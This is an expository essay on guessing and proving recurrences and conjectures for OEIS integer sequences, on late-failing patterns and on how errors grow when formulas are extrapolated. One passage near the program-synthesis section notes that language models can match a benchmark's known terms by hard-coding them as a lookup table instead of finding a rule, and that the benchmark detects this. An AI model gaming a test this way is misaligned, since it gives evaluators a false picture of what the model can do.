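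The OEIS in that title is the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a public database of more than 360,000 series. The contributor R. J. Mathar has added many recurrences to it as conjectures, and a search for them in July 2017 gave 450 hits. Ekhad and colleagues collected 33 of these conjectures for which the OEIS also gave a generating function. (Ekhad is Zeilberger's computer, which he lists as a co-author.) A generating function is a single expression whose expansion in powers of x has the terms of the series as its coefficients. Their program proved all 33 conjectures in about three seconds.

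The program first derives a recurrence from the generating function by a standard algorithm. This recurrence is certainly correct, but it often has a higher order than the one Mathar guessed, so the program must still show that the guessed one follows from it. The Fibonacci numbers are a small example. Suppose we have proved only that F(n+3) = 2F(n+2) − F(n), and guess that F(n+2) = F(n+1) + F(n). Let b(n) = F(n+2) − F(n+1) − F(n) be the error of the guess. Rearranging the proved recurrence gives b(n+1) = b(n), so the error never changes. It is 0 at the start, so the guess is always right. The program does the same for recurrences with polynomial coefficients, using a version of long division to find the recurrence that the errors satisfy.

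Some of these conjectures are even easier. Niu (2026), in *Three short proofs of Mathar's 2014 conjecture for OEIS A002627*, considers the series 0, 1, 3, 10, 41, …, defined by a(n) = n × a(n−1) + 1. Mathar conjectured that

a(n) = (n+1) × a(n−1) − (n−1) × a(n−2)

The recurrence can be proved by subtracting the definition for n − 1 from the definition for n, which cancels the 1. The OEIS still listed it as a conjecture after twelve years. Niu's explanation is that guessing software looks only for recurrences without an added constant, so it returns the longer version without showing that this version follows from the definition. Another of Mathar's recurrences went unproved for ten years, according to *A short proof of Mathar's 2016 recurrence conjecture for OEIS A176677* (2026).

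Zeilberger and his co-authors see little point in writing out more proofs like these. They suggest the label "provable conjecture" for cases where a known method would certainly produce a proof, and would accept a check of the first 300 terms instead. Relying on that check is sensible, but 300 is a rule of thumb, and a leading coefficient could still be zero beyond that point.

### Guessing without a proved class

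Often nobody has shown that a series obeys any recurrence at all, and a program simply looks for one. It chooses an order r and a degree d and searches for polynomials p₀, …, pᵣ of degree at most d such that

p₀(n)a(n) + p₁(n)a(n+1) + … + pᵣ(n)a(n+r) = 0

wherever the known terms allow a test. Each polynomial has d + 1 coefficients, so there are (r+1)(d+1) unknowns. T known terms give T − r equations. Setting every coefficient to zero always works and means nothing. When there are fewer equations than unknowns, other solutions exist whatever the terms are, so finding one is no evidence either. When there are at least as many equations as unknowns, most lists of numbers have no other solution.

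A recurrence of order one and degree one, for instance, has four unknown coefficients. Any four terms give three equations, so some recurrence of this size always fits them. The five terms 1, 1, 2, 6, 24 give four equations, and the factorial recurrence satisfies all of them. Five random numbers would almost never fit a recurrence of this size, and each further term is another test that a wrong guess could fail.

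A surplus term is stronger evidence the harder it is to match by accident. A wrong recurrence is unlikely to produce the right twenty-digit number, but it can easily produce another 2 in a series whose recent terms are all 2. In *Guessing with Little Data*, Kauers and Koutschan (2022) listed 4.7 billion combinations of small starting values and order-two recurrences with small coefficients, and kept those whose terms were whole numbers. Only one of the resulting series had 265,729 at position 8. That term identifies the recurrence if the recurrence is on the list, but a single term gives no reason to think that it is.

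### Recurrences from too few terms

Kauers and Koutschan's paper is mainly about the case where there are fewer equations than unknowns and getting more terms would take too much computation. Infinitely many recurrences then fit. Their program again applies the preference for short descriptions and picks a recurrence whose coefficients are small whole numbers, because one that fits only by accident usually has coefficients with many digits.

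One of their examples is the series 1, 2, 4, 9, 23, 65, the running totals of the Catalan numbers 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, which appear in many counting problems. At order two and degree one, the six terms give four equations for six unknowns. Both of these recurrences fit, counting positions from n = 0:

(4n + 6)a(n) − (5n + 9)a(n+1) + (n + 3)a(n+2) = 0

(11n − 4)a(n) − (9n − 10)a(n+1) + (2n − 4)a(n+2) = 0

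The first has smaller coefficients overall and correctly predicts 197 for the next term. The second predicts 192.5, which cannot be a total of whole numbers. On about 6,700 OEIS series whose recurrences ordinary guessing could already find, the new method needed an average of 61% as many terms as ordinary guessing.

Kauers and Koutschan then turned to the roughly 7,500 series that the OEIS labels "hard", meaning that further terms are laborious to compute. They dropped those with "prime" in the description, since they are unlikely to obey a recurrence of this kind, and kept the 545 with 30 to 150 known terms. Ordinary guessing found no recurrence for any of them. For 37 of them, the new method found a recurrence whose next ten predicted terms were all whole numbers. The researchers doubted most of these recurrences, one of which implied that every term from position 30 onwards is 29.

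Kauers and Koutschan believed two of the formulas. One, for a series about palindromic numbers, agreed with a formula already proved in a related OEIS entry. The other is a recurrence for A189281, which counts the orderings of 1 to n in which no number k has k + 2 two places after it. The recurrence has 77 coefficients, and the 36 known terms give only 26 equations. But the program found the same recurrence from 29 terms, and its predictions up to position 100 were whole numbers. Kauers and Koutschan also computed four new terms, and all four matched. A match on terms not used in the search is stronger evidence than a match on terms used to choose the coefficients.

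Kauers and Koutschan (2023), in *Some D-Finite and Some Possibly D-Finite Sequences in the OEIS*, went through about 600 hits from a wider scan of the OEIS one by one. Many were clearly right and many clearly wrong. For some series that soon became constant, the program had just chosen coefficients to fit the irregular terms at the start. A direct count showed that one suspicious recurrence was sound and that the OEIS had the wrong 27th term, 9,168 instead of 9,256. The recurrence had looked like an artefact because its coefficients were zero at n = 26 and n = 27, so it put no constraint on the 27th term.

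The final list has 22 series. The researchers proved the guessed recurrence for eight of them. For five more, they proved that some recurrence exists but could not establish which one. One of these five counts certain grids with four rows and n columns, and the transfer-matrix method guarantees that it has a recurrence. But when their server, which had 256 gigabytes of memory, ran out after a month of computing, they had 80 terms, too few to find the recurrence.

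Nine cases remained open. One is the number of orderings of 2n numbers that contain n numbers in increasing order, not necessarily next to each other. The recurrence guessed for it in 2023 had 110 coefficients and was fitted to 42 terms, which give 38 equations. Kauers and Wang (2026) proved it in *Recurrences for permutations with long increasing subsequences*. They computed a much larger table of related counts and guessed two simpler recurrences from it. They proved those two with the theory of symmetry groups, then used computer algebra to derive the 2023 recurrence from them. Choosing small coefficients had led to the right recurrence among infinitely many here, but the proof needed facts about the orderings that are not in any list of terms.

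### Pisot sequences

Pisot sequences, named after the French mathematician Charles Pisot, can match a wrong recurrence for thousands of terms. Each starts with two whole numbers x and y, with y larger than x. Every later term is the square of the previous term divided by the term before that, rounded to the nearest whole number:

a(n) = a(n−1)² / a(n−2), rounded

Without the rounding, the terms would grow by the same factor y/x at every step. Ekhad, Sloane and Zeilberger (2016), in *Automated Proofs (or Disproofs) of Linear Recurrences Satisfied by Pisot Sequences*, work through the sequence that starts with 4 and 7. It appears to obey a recurrence of order three:

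| n | a(n−1)² / a(n−2) | Rounded | 2a(n−1) − a(n−2) + a(n−3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.57 | 21 | 21 |
| 4 | 36.75 | 37 | 37 |
| 5 | 65.19 | 65 | 65 |
| 6 | 114.19 | 114 | 114 |
| 7 | 199.94 | 200 | 200 |

The finite-check theorem for constant coefficients doesn't apply here. It requires both series to satisfy recurrences with constant coefficients, and the rounding rule doesn't guarantee that a Pisot sequence satisfies one.

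The proof instead starts with the series that the recurrence generates and shows that this series follows the rounding rule. This requires the unrounded quotient to always stay within 0.5 of the recurrence's next term. In the table, the gap between them is −0.43, −0.25, 0.19, 0.19 and −0.06, so it seems to be shrinking.

We can prove that the gap between the quotient and the next term keeps shrinking by writing the recurrence's terms as sums of powers. Replacing a(n) by tⁿ in the recurrence gives the equation t³ = 2t² − t + 1, which has three solutions, called roots. Each a(n) is a sum of fixed multiples of the nth powers of these roots. The largest root is about 1.755 and accounts for the growth. The other two are complex numbers of size 0.755. If only the largest root contributed, the quotient would equal the next term exactly, so the gap comes from the smaller roots and shrinks roughly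 in proportion to 0.755ⁿ. From some position on, the gap is therefore below one half, and a computer can check the finitely many terms before that.

The sequence that starts with 30 and 989 behaves differently. It obeys

a(n) = 33a(n−1) − 2a(n−2) + 30a(n−3) − 11a(n−4)

from n = 4 to n = 15,888, but not at n = 15,889. The recurrence's second-largest root has size 1.0000376, just above 1, so the gap slowly grows instead of shrinking. It swings above and below zero, and after the first few terms the size of the swings is close to

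0.27514 × 1.0000376ⁿ

The recurrence holds as long as this is less than one half. Taking logarithms gives 0.000037596 × n < 0.59733, which is true up to n = 15,888. At the next position the quotient rounds to the neighbouring whole number, so the true term and the predicted one, each about 24,000 digits long, differ by 1.

This recurrence matched more than 15,000 terms, most of them thousands of digits long, because rounding hid the same small discrepancy each time until it became too large. The matches were therefore not independent evidence, although by the usual count of equations and unknowns they gave overwhelming support to a recurrence with only four coefficients. The two series share their first 15,889 terms without being equal, so by the finite-check theorem, if the Pisot sequence obeys any linear recurrence with constant coefficients, that recurrence has order at least 15,886.

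Ekhad and colleagues turned this analysis into a program that fits a recurrence to the early terms by solving linear equations, then computes the sizes of the roots. If every root except the largest has size below 1, the program finds the position after which the gap must stay under one half, then checks the earlier terms to complete the proof. If a second root has size above 1, the recurrence eventually fails, however many terms agree, by a theorem of Peter Flor and David Boyd. The program searches only up to a chosen order, so when it finds no candidate, a recurrence of higher order may still exist.

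It proved conjectured recurrences for 21 OEIS entries, including the one for the sequence that starts with 4 and 7. The OEIS had listed that recurrence as a conjecture and noted that it held up to n = 50,000.

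## How often does a pattern that fits every known term fail later?

Many patterns are unproven and rest only on the terms they match. Richard Guy collected dozens that held for the first few terms and then failed. In 1988 he offered a half-serious explanation, the strong law of small numbers: "There aren't enough small numbers to meet the ..." For instance, there are only 100,000 lists of five one-digit numbers, while the OEIS has more than 360,000 series. If even a third of those series begin with five one-digit terms, some must share the same first five.

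One well-known pattern that fails is that 2^p − 1 is prime whenever p is prime. It holds for p = 2, 3, 5 and 7, which give 3, 7, 31 and 127, but fails for p = 11, which gives 2,047 = 23 × 89. The first two matches were weak evidence because most small odd numbers are prime, including three of the four from 3 to 9.

Such coincidences are rarer among larger numbers. But a pattern can also last because it depends on a condition that holds for a long time before failing.

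### The Borwein integrals

In 2001, David and Jonathan Borwein published a family of integrals in which the first seven have the same value and the eighth does not. The first is the area under the curve sin(x)/x from zero to infinity, counting area below the axis as negative, and it equals π/2. The area stays exactly π/2 when we multiply the curve by sin(x/3)/(x/3), and then by the matching factors for 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13 in turn. When we add the factor for 15, the area falls short of π/2 by about 0.000000000023.

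The reason is easier to see in an equivalent problem about probability. A walker starts at zero and takes one random step for each added factor. The first step is anywhere from −1/3 to 1/3, the second anywhere from −1/5 to 1/5, and so on. The integral equals π/2 times the probability that the walker ends up within a distance of 1 from the start. With steps up to 1/13, the farthest the walker can get is

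1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + 1/9 + 1/11 + 1/13 ≈ 0.955

so the probability is exactly 1. The next step raises the maximum to about 1.022. The walker can now end up too far away, but only if almost every step is close to its full length and in the same direction. The probability of that is about 1 in 68 billion.

The seven values are equal because the sum of the fractions stays below 1, so they are not seven independent pieces of evidence. Similarly, some Pisot sequences agree with a wrong recurrence for many terms because of rounding. Multiplying every integrand by 2cos(x) makes the run of equal integrals longer. It raises the limit from 1 to 2, and the fractions add up so slowly that the first 56 integrals equal π/2. The 57th, which adds the factor for 113, first differs from π/2 at the 138th decimal place, so a calculation to 100 places would appear to confirm the pattern.

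### Pólya's conjecture

In 1919 the Hungarian mathematician George Pólya considered how many prime factors whole numbers have, counting repeats. For example, 18 = 2 × 3 × 3 has three and 60 = 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 has four. Pólya's conjecture is that for every n from 2 onwards, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors. He showed that this would imply the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about how the primes are distributed, but he did not claim that the conjecture was true.

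C. Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that Pólya's conjecture has a counterexample, which he estimated would be near 1.845 × 10^361. R. Sherman Lehman found a far smaller one, n = 906,180,359, in 1960. Minoru Tanaka found the smallest, n = 906,150,257, in 1980.

The conjecture holds as long as the count of "even" numbers up to n minus the count of "odd" ones is not positive. This difference is approximately −0.685√n plus a sum of infinitely many waves. Each wave also grows like √n, and it completes a cycle whenever n is multiplied by a certain factor that differs from wave to wave. The waves usually cancel each other enough to leave the difference negative. The failure comes so late because the difference becomes positive only when many crests nearly coincide.

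This happens just after 906 million. At n = 906,316,571, the steady part is about −20,600 and the waves add up to about 21,400, which leaves a difference of 829. By 906.5 million the conjecture holds again. By a heuristic estimate, it fails for about 0.012% of all n, measured on a logarithmic scale. So someone could check hundreds of millions of cases without finding an exception and still have no good reason to expect that none exists.

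### 492 open conjectures

People retell these examples because the patterns failed so late, so the examples don't show how common late failures are. To estimate the rate, we would need a list of conjectures that someone drew up before knowing which were true.

The OEIS contains many open conjectures. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) started with 2,649 of them and had a language model choose 500 that were interesting, not famous, and suitable for automated proof. They ended up with 492 translated into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Their system settled 44 of these.

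In *OEIS OPEN*, Adamczewski (2026) gave the same 492 statements to general-purpose language models. A model settled a conjecture by proving either it or its negation, and only proofs that passed the computer check counted. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, settled 147, or 30%. With a limit of $200, Claude Fable 5 settled 44 of 100 chosen at random from the set.

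The paper describes the 100 most expensive of the 153 conjectures that one or both of these models settled, of which 76 were proved and 24 disproved. It leaves out the other 53, which cost at most about $3 each. In the paper's chart for the random subset, disproofs make up roughly half of what each model settled. If the full set is similar, most of those 53 are disproofs.

### Where some of them failed

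Zhi-Wei Sun proposed 37% of the 492 conjectures, including several of the disproved ones. In 2015 he conjectured that only 1, 4 and 6 can be written in exactly one way as the count of primes up to k(k+1) plus the count of primes up to m(m+1)/2. But 51,156 can also be written in only one way, as 58 + 51,098, with k = 16 and m = 1,119.

Another of his conjectures is about sums of four squares, x² + y² + z² + w², in which z is positive and yz(5x² + 7y² + 9z²) is a square. Sun thought that a number has exactly one such sum only if it is 1, 7, 23, 647 or 863, or one of these multiplied by a power of 4. The model checked 34,692 ways of writing 69,383 as a sum of four squares and found that only 187² + 147² + 6² + 113² meets the conditions, so 69,383 should have been on the list as well.

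Both conjectures give a supposedly complete list of exceptions. Larger numbers tend to have more representations, so numbers with only one become rare, but they can still turn up among the infinitely many numbers left to check. Three more of the disproved conjectures gave incomplete lists, and the number missing from one of them was 28,996,592,704,045,424,640.

Sun's third conjecture here is about the series 2^k − k, which begins 1, 2, 5, 12, 27. He conjectured that it always takes fewer than 2(p − 1) terms for every possible remainder on division by n to appear, where p is the nth prime. For n = 550,172, that limit is at most 17,135,926. The remainder 63,945 does not appear in the first 17,135,926 terms, so the conjecture is false.

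Sometimes a single unusual prime causes the failure. In 2019, Amiram Eldar and Thomas Ordowski proposed two tests meant to identify primes, but both wrongly accept 283,686,649, which is 16,843². For any prime p of at least 5, the numerator of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(p−1) is divisible by p², but for p = 16,843 it is also divisible by p³. Only one other prime with this property is known, and it is larger, so checking smaller primes does not reveal the failure at 16,843². A similar conjecture fails at 1,194,648, one less than the square of 1,093, another exceptional prime.

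One of the disproved conjectures is a formula for the terms themselves. Giorgos Kalogeropoulos studied a series in which each term depends on the greatest common divisor of the two terms before it. In 2022 he conjectured that from position 3,775 onwards each term is the sum of the previous two, plus 1, which gives a closed-form formula in terms of Fibonacci numbers. The formula can hold only while neighbouring terms have no common factor. If it held long enough, the prime 195,318,521,017 would divide two neighbouring terms, so the formula must fail at position 249,580,077,008 or earlier.

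The term at that position would have about 52 billion digits, so nobody would have found this failure by listing terms and comparing them with the formula. The proof uses only remainders after division by that prime, which avoids writing the term out.

### Why 24 in 100 is not a failure rate

The list shows that at least 76 of the 492 formal statements are true and at least 24 are false. It doesn't show whether the other 392 are true or false, so the share of false statements could be anywhere from 5% to 85%.

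Disproofs are probably overrepresented among the settled conjectures, because a counterexample can be a single number that a model finds by running a search program, whereas a proof has to cover every case. But a false conjecture whose first counterexample has hundreds of digits may stay open as long as a true one that is hard to prove. The bias may therefore change with the budget, though the size of that change can't be determined from the results so far.

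The conjectures had also been selected before any model began, because people usually don't submit a pattern they have already seen fail. Adamczewski recorded who proposed each conjecture and when, but not how many terms they had checked. This matters because failing after 50 known terms is very different from failing after 50 million. For 47% of the conjectures, the OEIS entry for the underlying series lists no links or references, so many of them may never have had a serious test.

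Most of the conjectures concern divisibility, limits, bounds or whether a certain number ever appears. Only about ten of the 100 in the list give a rule for every term of a series or equate two such rules. The models proved nearly all of those, and only the Fibonacci formula has a sound disproof. This is encouraging for formulas, but ten cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the formulas that the models could prove may have been easy.

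### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

In August 2026, Adamczewski announced the results of *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (2026) on SeqFan, a mailing list about integer sequences. Antti Karttunen replied within hours that the disproof of one of his conjectures was "certainly false". The conjecture involves A376418, but the disproof had used A129251 instead.

D. S. McNeil found another case. The OEIS conjecture was that a certain series is defined at every positive position, but the Lean version also included position zero, where the model disproved it. The disproof did not affect the original conjecture, a point included in a second model's plain-language explanation of the proof.

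M. F. Hasler asked how a wrong disproof could pass a check that is supposed to be fully reliable. Adamczewski answered that the Lean statements were wrong. He had used the translations by Tsoukalas and colleagues without checking them further. The computer confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended.

As a safeguard, Tsoukalas and colleagues required their system to prove that the Lean definition of the series gave the right first few terms before it attempted a conjecture. This catches many mistakes, but it has the same weakness as any match on a few terms, since a wrong definition can agree with the right one at the start. It also tests only the series, not the rest of the conjecture. Because of these limits, their manual review of all 44 results matters more. By late August, models in Adamczewski's experiments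 had settled 160 of the conjectures, and he was asking readers to check the translations themselves.

Adamczewski advised distrusting any result that cost less than $5, because a faulty statement is often easy to settle. The two examples from the mailing list cost about $1 or less. That threshold would make all 53 unlisted results suspect, including any disproofs among them. Of the 85 listed results that cost $5 or more, 22 are disproofs, so the share is still about a quarter.

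But the price is only a rough guide. Karttunen's conjecture appears in the paper's list with a cost of $6, evidently from a different run. A proof in the same list that cost $10 concerns the largest number of regions that n regular pentagrams can form. The Lean version left out the geometry and defined the number of regions so that it could never exceed the conjectured maximum. The proof is valid, but it doesn't establish anything about pentagrams.

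### Formulas found by searching the OEIS

In *Prove or Disprove. 100 Conjectures from the OEIS*, Stephan (2004) published more than 100 conjectures that he had found by searching the database's terms by computer. Many are closed-form rules or recurrences that matched the terms then available.

Within about a year, readers had proved at least 78 of the conjectures. For three of these, they first had to correct the printed formula, for example by adding a missing "+1". Luke Pebody disproved another conjecture, whose first counterexample is 48,862. Proofs far outnumbered disproofs, unlike in the chart for Adamczewski's random subset.

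The two collections aren't directly comparable. Stephan chose some of his conjectures because they were surprising, and many of the proofs took only a few lines. A match between two simple formulas may also be better evidence than a list of exceptions that has stopped growing, because any new term could reveal a difference between the formulas. Most new cases don't test whether a list of rare exceptions is complete, since they wouldn't be exceptions either way.

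### Programs that match the known terms

A more direct way to measure failure is to fit a rule to some terms and test it on others. This is practical on a large scale when the rules are programs, because a program that prints the known terms can usually be run to print more. In 2022 Thibault Gauthier and Josef Urban built a system that learned to write programs for OEIS series without any examples written by people. It began with random programs, kept those that reproduced a series, and trained on them to propose better ones. It found programs for about 28,000 series, and a later version they built with Miroslav Olšák found them for more than 78,000.

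For about half of those series, the OEIS had at least 100 additional terms that the search had not used. The researchers ran the shortest and the fastest program they had found for each series on these terms. Many programs did not finish in time. Among those that did, about nine in ten of the shortest and a little over three quarters of the fastest got all the additional terms right.

Among programs that had matched every term they were given, roughly one in ten of the short ones and more than one in five of the fast ones failed within the next 100 terms. These figures are the closest here to a real failure rate, but they leave out programs that ran out of time and count a program that first goes wrong at the thousandth additional term as a success. Short programs did better, which fits the idea that a short rule is less likely to match by accident, although the two groups may also differ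 in other ways.

A common cause of failure was an approximation to a number such as π. For example, the multiples of π, rounded down, form the series 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and so on. A program that uses 355/113 in place of π gives the correct term at every position from 1 to 112. At position 113 it gives 355, but 113π is slightly below 355, so the correct term is 354. The fraction is too large by less than one part in ten million, which is too small an error to change any earlier term after rounding.

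Language models can also write such programs, but they can match the known terms even more simply by copying them into the program as a lookup table. Such a program fits perfectly but has no rule for continuing the series. *Benchmarking Large Language Models with Integer Sequence Generation Tasks* (2024) therefore uses an automatic detector for lookup tables, which the researchers compared with human judgements. Half of the benchmark's series are recent additions to the OEIS, which models are less likely to have memorised. In a version with models from 2025, those trained to reason step by step did much better than the others, but performance on the harder series was still poor.

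## How fast does a small error grow outside the fitted range?

Measurements contain errors, unlike the terms of a number series, and these errors shift the constants of a fitted formula. The resulting error in the formula's predictions grows with distance from the data.

### Five weighings

Suppose someone weighs a growing culture at hours 1 to 5, gets a₁ to a₅, and fits a quartic through all five values. By the recurrence that every quartic obeys, its prediction for hour 6 is

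a₁ − 5a₂ + 10a₃ − 10a₄ + 5a₅

If each weighing is off by at most e, the prediction for hour 6 is furthest off when all the errors push it in the same direction. The total error is then (1 + 5 + 10 + 10 + 5)e = 31e. For hour 10, the weights in the sum are 70, −315, 540, −420 and 126, so the total error can reach 1,471e. A scale accurate to 0.1 grams could therefore leave that prediction wrong by 147 grams. Between hours 1 and 5, the quartic multiplies the errors by at most about 2.2.

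Random errors partly cancel. If they are independent and typically of size e, the typical error of the prediction is about 16e at hour 6 and 767e at hour 10. Errors are magnified only if they differ from one weighing to the next. A scale that always reads 0.1 grams too high makes every prediction just 0.1 grams too high, because the weights given to the measurements add up to 1.

The same weights work for any evenly spaced measurements, such as the US census counts from 1910 to 2000 in MathWorks' *Predicting the US Population*. The table shows predictions of each census count from earlier ones, in millions of people.

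| Census | Actual | Quartic through the previous five | Line through the previous two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 179.3 | 232.2 | 169.7 |
| 1970 | 203.2 | 196.0 | 207.9 |
| 1980 | 226.5 | 194.7 | 227.1 |
| 1990 | 249.6 | 271.8 | 249.8 |
| 2000 | 281.4 | 269.3 | 272.8 |

On average, the quartic misses by 25 million people and the line by less than 5 million. The quartic mostly amplifies real unevenness in growth here, rather than miscounting. The population grew by only 8.5 million in the 1930s, and the 1940 count has a weight of −10 in the prediction for 1960, so each million fewer people in the 1940 count adds ten million to that prediction.

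A closer fit doesn't make a formula more reliable outside the fitted range. In *A Sixty-Year Old Program for Predicting the Future*, Moler (2024) fits polynomials to the 13 censuses from 1900 to 2020. R², which equals 1 for a perfect fit, rises with the degree and reaches 1 at degree 12. Moler still calls extrapolating with polynomials "a risky business".

### Chebyshev polynomials

The polynomials named after the Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev show how bad the amplification can get. To use them, we rescale the fitted range to run from −1 to 1, which puts hour 6 at x = 1.5 and hour 10 at x = 3.5. The Chebyshev polynomial of degree four is

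T₄(x) = 8x⁴ − 8x² + 1

The Chebyshev polynomial 8x⁴ − 8x² + 1 stays between −1 and 1 when x is between −1 and 1, swinging back and forth and reaching 1 or −1 at five points. Outside that range it grows quickly, to 23.5 at x = 1.5 and 1,103.5 at x = 3.5.

No quartic that stays between −1 and 1 inside the range can be larger than T₄ outside it. Sachdeva and Vishnoi (2013) give a short proof in *Approximation Theory and the Design of Fast Algorithms*. Suppose some quartic were larger than T₄ at a point y outside the range. We could scale it down until it equalled T₄ at y, and it would then stay strictly between −1 and 1 inside the range. T₄ goes from 1 to −1 or back four times there, so it would cross the scaled quartic at least four times. Counting y, the two would agree at five points, which would make them the same polynomial. That is impossible because T₄ reaches 1 inside the range and the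 scaled quartic does not.

This limits how far apart two fits can be, because the difference between two quartics is also a polynomial of degree at most four. If they stay within e of each other throughout the range, they can differ by at most 23.5e at hour 6 and 1,103.5e at hour 10. The hourly weighings gave 31e and 1,471e because they compare the curves at only five points, and the curves can differ by more in between. According to *Sketching and Streaming Entropy via Approximation Theory* (2008), the Chebyshev limit holds even if we check only the points where the Chebyshev polynomial reaches 1 or −1. For the culture, these are hours 1, 1.59, 3, 4.41 and 5, so weighing it at those times instead of hourly would reduce the worst case to those limits.

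For any degree d, the Chebyshev polynomial is

T_d(x) = ½(x + √(x² − 1))^d + ½(x − √(x² − 1))^d

The first bracket is about 2.6 at hour 6 and 6.9 at hour 10, and each additional degree multiplies the amplification by roughly that much:

| Degree | Amplification at hour 6 | Amplification at hour 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 23.5 |
| 4 | 23.5 | 1,103.5 |
| 10 | 7,563.5 | 114 million |

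Repeated measurements reduce random errors, but slowly. *Some overview on unbiased interpolation and extrapolation designs* (Broniatowski and Celant, 2014) explains how to divide a fixed number of measurements among the Chebyshev points to make one prediction as precise as possible. With n measurements divided this way, the prediction's typical error is T_d(x)/√n times that of a single measurement. To predict the culture's weight at hour 10 as precisely as one weighing would measure it, we would need 13 weighings if the culture grew along a straight line, but about 1.2 million if it followed a quartic. These figures also assume that we know the degree, which the paper calls an "important and strong assumption".

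### Runge's phenomenon

High-degree polynomials can also have large errors inside the fitted range, even when the data are exact. Carl Runge described this problem in 1901. His standard example is the smooth function 1/(1 + 25x²), with a polynomial fitted through its values at equally spaced points from −1 to 1. With 11 points, the polynomial gives 1.92 at x = 0.95, where the true value is 0.04. With 21 points, it is wrong by about 60 at x = 0.975, and the errors keep growing as we add points.

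Placing the points closer together towards the ends of the range, as with Chebyshev points, solves Runge's problem inside the range, but a quartic still multiplies errors by 1,103.5 at hour 10, which is outside it.

If the points have to be equally spaced, the other remedy is to fit a polynomial of much lower degree that passes near the points instead of through them. Adcock and Shadrin (2021), in *Fast and stable approximation of analytic functions from equispaced samples via polynomial frames*, explain that a polynomial of degree d can be small at all m + 1 points but larger between them by a factor that grows exponentially with d²/m. To prevent this, the number of points must grow with the square of the degree. They also prove that a number of points proportional to the degree is enough if the fitting method rules out polynomials that become huge just outside the range and we accept a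 small fixed error.

### How far a smooth function can be extrapolated

Most quantities don't follow a polynomial exactly, but many are analytic, meaning that a convergent power series gives their value near every point. *Analysis of the Ill-Conditioning of the Discrete Inverse Laplace transform* (2026) notes that exact values on a short interval determine such a function wherever it remains analytic, but that small errors "may be amplified dramatically". Trefethen (2019) proves in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation* that values with any error at all put no limit on the function outside the interval. A limit requires a further assumption, such as a maximum size for the function in some region around the data.

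Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable Extrapolation of Analytic Functions*, use an ellipse in the complex plane as this region. Its foci are at −1 and 1, and its size is given by ρ, the sum of half its length and half its width. The function must be analytic inside the ellipse and no larger than some number Q. The ellipse meets the real line at

x = (ρ + 1/ρ)/2

and this is as far as the data allow us to extrapolate. For example, 1/(1 + x²) looks harmless at every real x, but it becomes infinite at the imaginary numbers i and −i. The largest ellipse that avoids them has ρ = 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414 and ends at x = √2 ≈ 1.414. Polynomials fitted between −1 and 1 therefore can't be relied on beyond 1.414, although nothing unusual happens to the function there.

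To see what happens before that point, let s = x + √(x² − 1), the quantity in the first bracket of the Chebyshev formula. A polynomial of degree M fitted to many samples, each wrong by at most e, has an error of roughly

Q(s/ρ)^M + e × s^M

The first part is what the polynomial misses of the true function, and it shrinks as the degree rises. The second part is the amplified measurement error, which grows with the degree. The two are equal when ρ^M = Q/e, so that is about the best degree to choose. The error is then roughly

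Q(e/Q)^α, where α = 1 − log s / log ρ

In other words, α is the share of the accurate digits in the data that survives in the prediction. It falls from 1 at the edge of the data to 0 at the end of the ellipse. For a function with ρ = 2.414, measured to ten digits, this gives:

| x | Share of digits that survives | Accurate digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 10 |
| 1.1 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 1.2 | 29% | 2.9 |
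| 1.3 | 14% | 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 2% | 0.2 |

The table leaves out constant factors, which would make the last rows somewhat worse. Measuring to 20 digits would double every number in the last column but wouldn't move the end of the ellipse.

With N + 1 equally spaced samples, Demanet and Townsend also keep the degree at or below ½√N. They prove that within this limit, small errors in the samples cause only small changes in the fitted polynomial inside the range. At much higher degrees, the polynomial can again be small at the samples and very large between them. If Q is 1, the degree for ten-digit data is 26, which requires about 2,700 samples. A quartic requires 65 samples, and the five weighings would support only a straight line. In practice, degrees up to about 2√N behave similarly, so the limit is conservative.

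Once there are enough samples, adding more doesn't reduce the worst-case effect of the errors. If the errors are random and independent, averaging helps, but it takes 100 times as many samples to reduce their effect tenfold.

A better method wouldn't help much either. Demanet and Townsend construct a function that stays within e of zero across the fitted range but grows outside it about as fast as their error formula allows. Measurements with errors of size e could come from either this function or zero, so any method must be badly wrong about at least one of them outside the range.

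How quickly accuracy is lost depends on the region where the function is known to be analytic and bounded. Trefethen considers the case where that region is only a strip extending a distance of 1 to either side of the line of extrapolation. The number of accurate digits then falls exponentially with distance along the line. At a distance of 2π, it is smaller by a factor of about 15,000, so getting three accurate digits there would require 45,000 in the data.

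*Stable Soft Extrapolation of Entire Functions* (Batenkov, Demanet and Mhaskar, 2018) studies the more favourable case of functions that are analytic everywhere and have a known limit on their growth. Better data extend the range of useful extrapolation for these functions, but only roughly in proportion to the number of accurate digits. That range is shorter for functions that can grow or oscillate faster.

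### Wrong constants and wrong form

Suppose the culture really doubles every hour, from 1 gram at hour 1 to 16 grams at hour 5, and each weighing has a typical error of 1%. One person fits an exponential curve by drawing the best straight line through the logarithms of the weights. Another fits a quartic through all five weights. Their predictions for hour 10, with the typical effect of the weighing errors, are:

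| | Prediction for hour 10 (grams) |
|---|---|
| True weight | 512 |
| Exponential | 512 ± 12 |
| Quartic | 256 ± 45 |

A better scale would shrink both margins, but the quartic would still predict about 256 grams. Its margin of 45 covers only the weighing errors, so it doesn't reveal the problem. Moler makes the same point about a degree-four fit to the census. That fit has an R² of 0.99, and its error estimates account for errors in the data "but not in the model".

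A formula of the right form can also be badly wrong far outside the fitted range, depending on which constant is inaccurate. If we estimate an hourly growth factor as 2.02 instead of 2, the 1% error compounds every hour, and the prediction is 2.7 times the true value after 100 hours and about 21,000 times the true value after 1,000. If a different quantity grows along a straight line and we estimate its hourly slope as 2.02 instead of 2, the predicted increase is too high by 2 after 100 hours and by 20 after 1,000, which is 1% in both cases.

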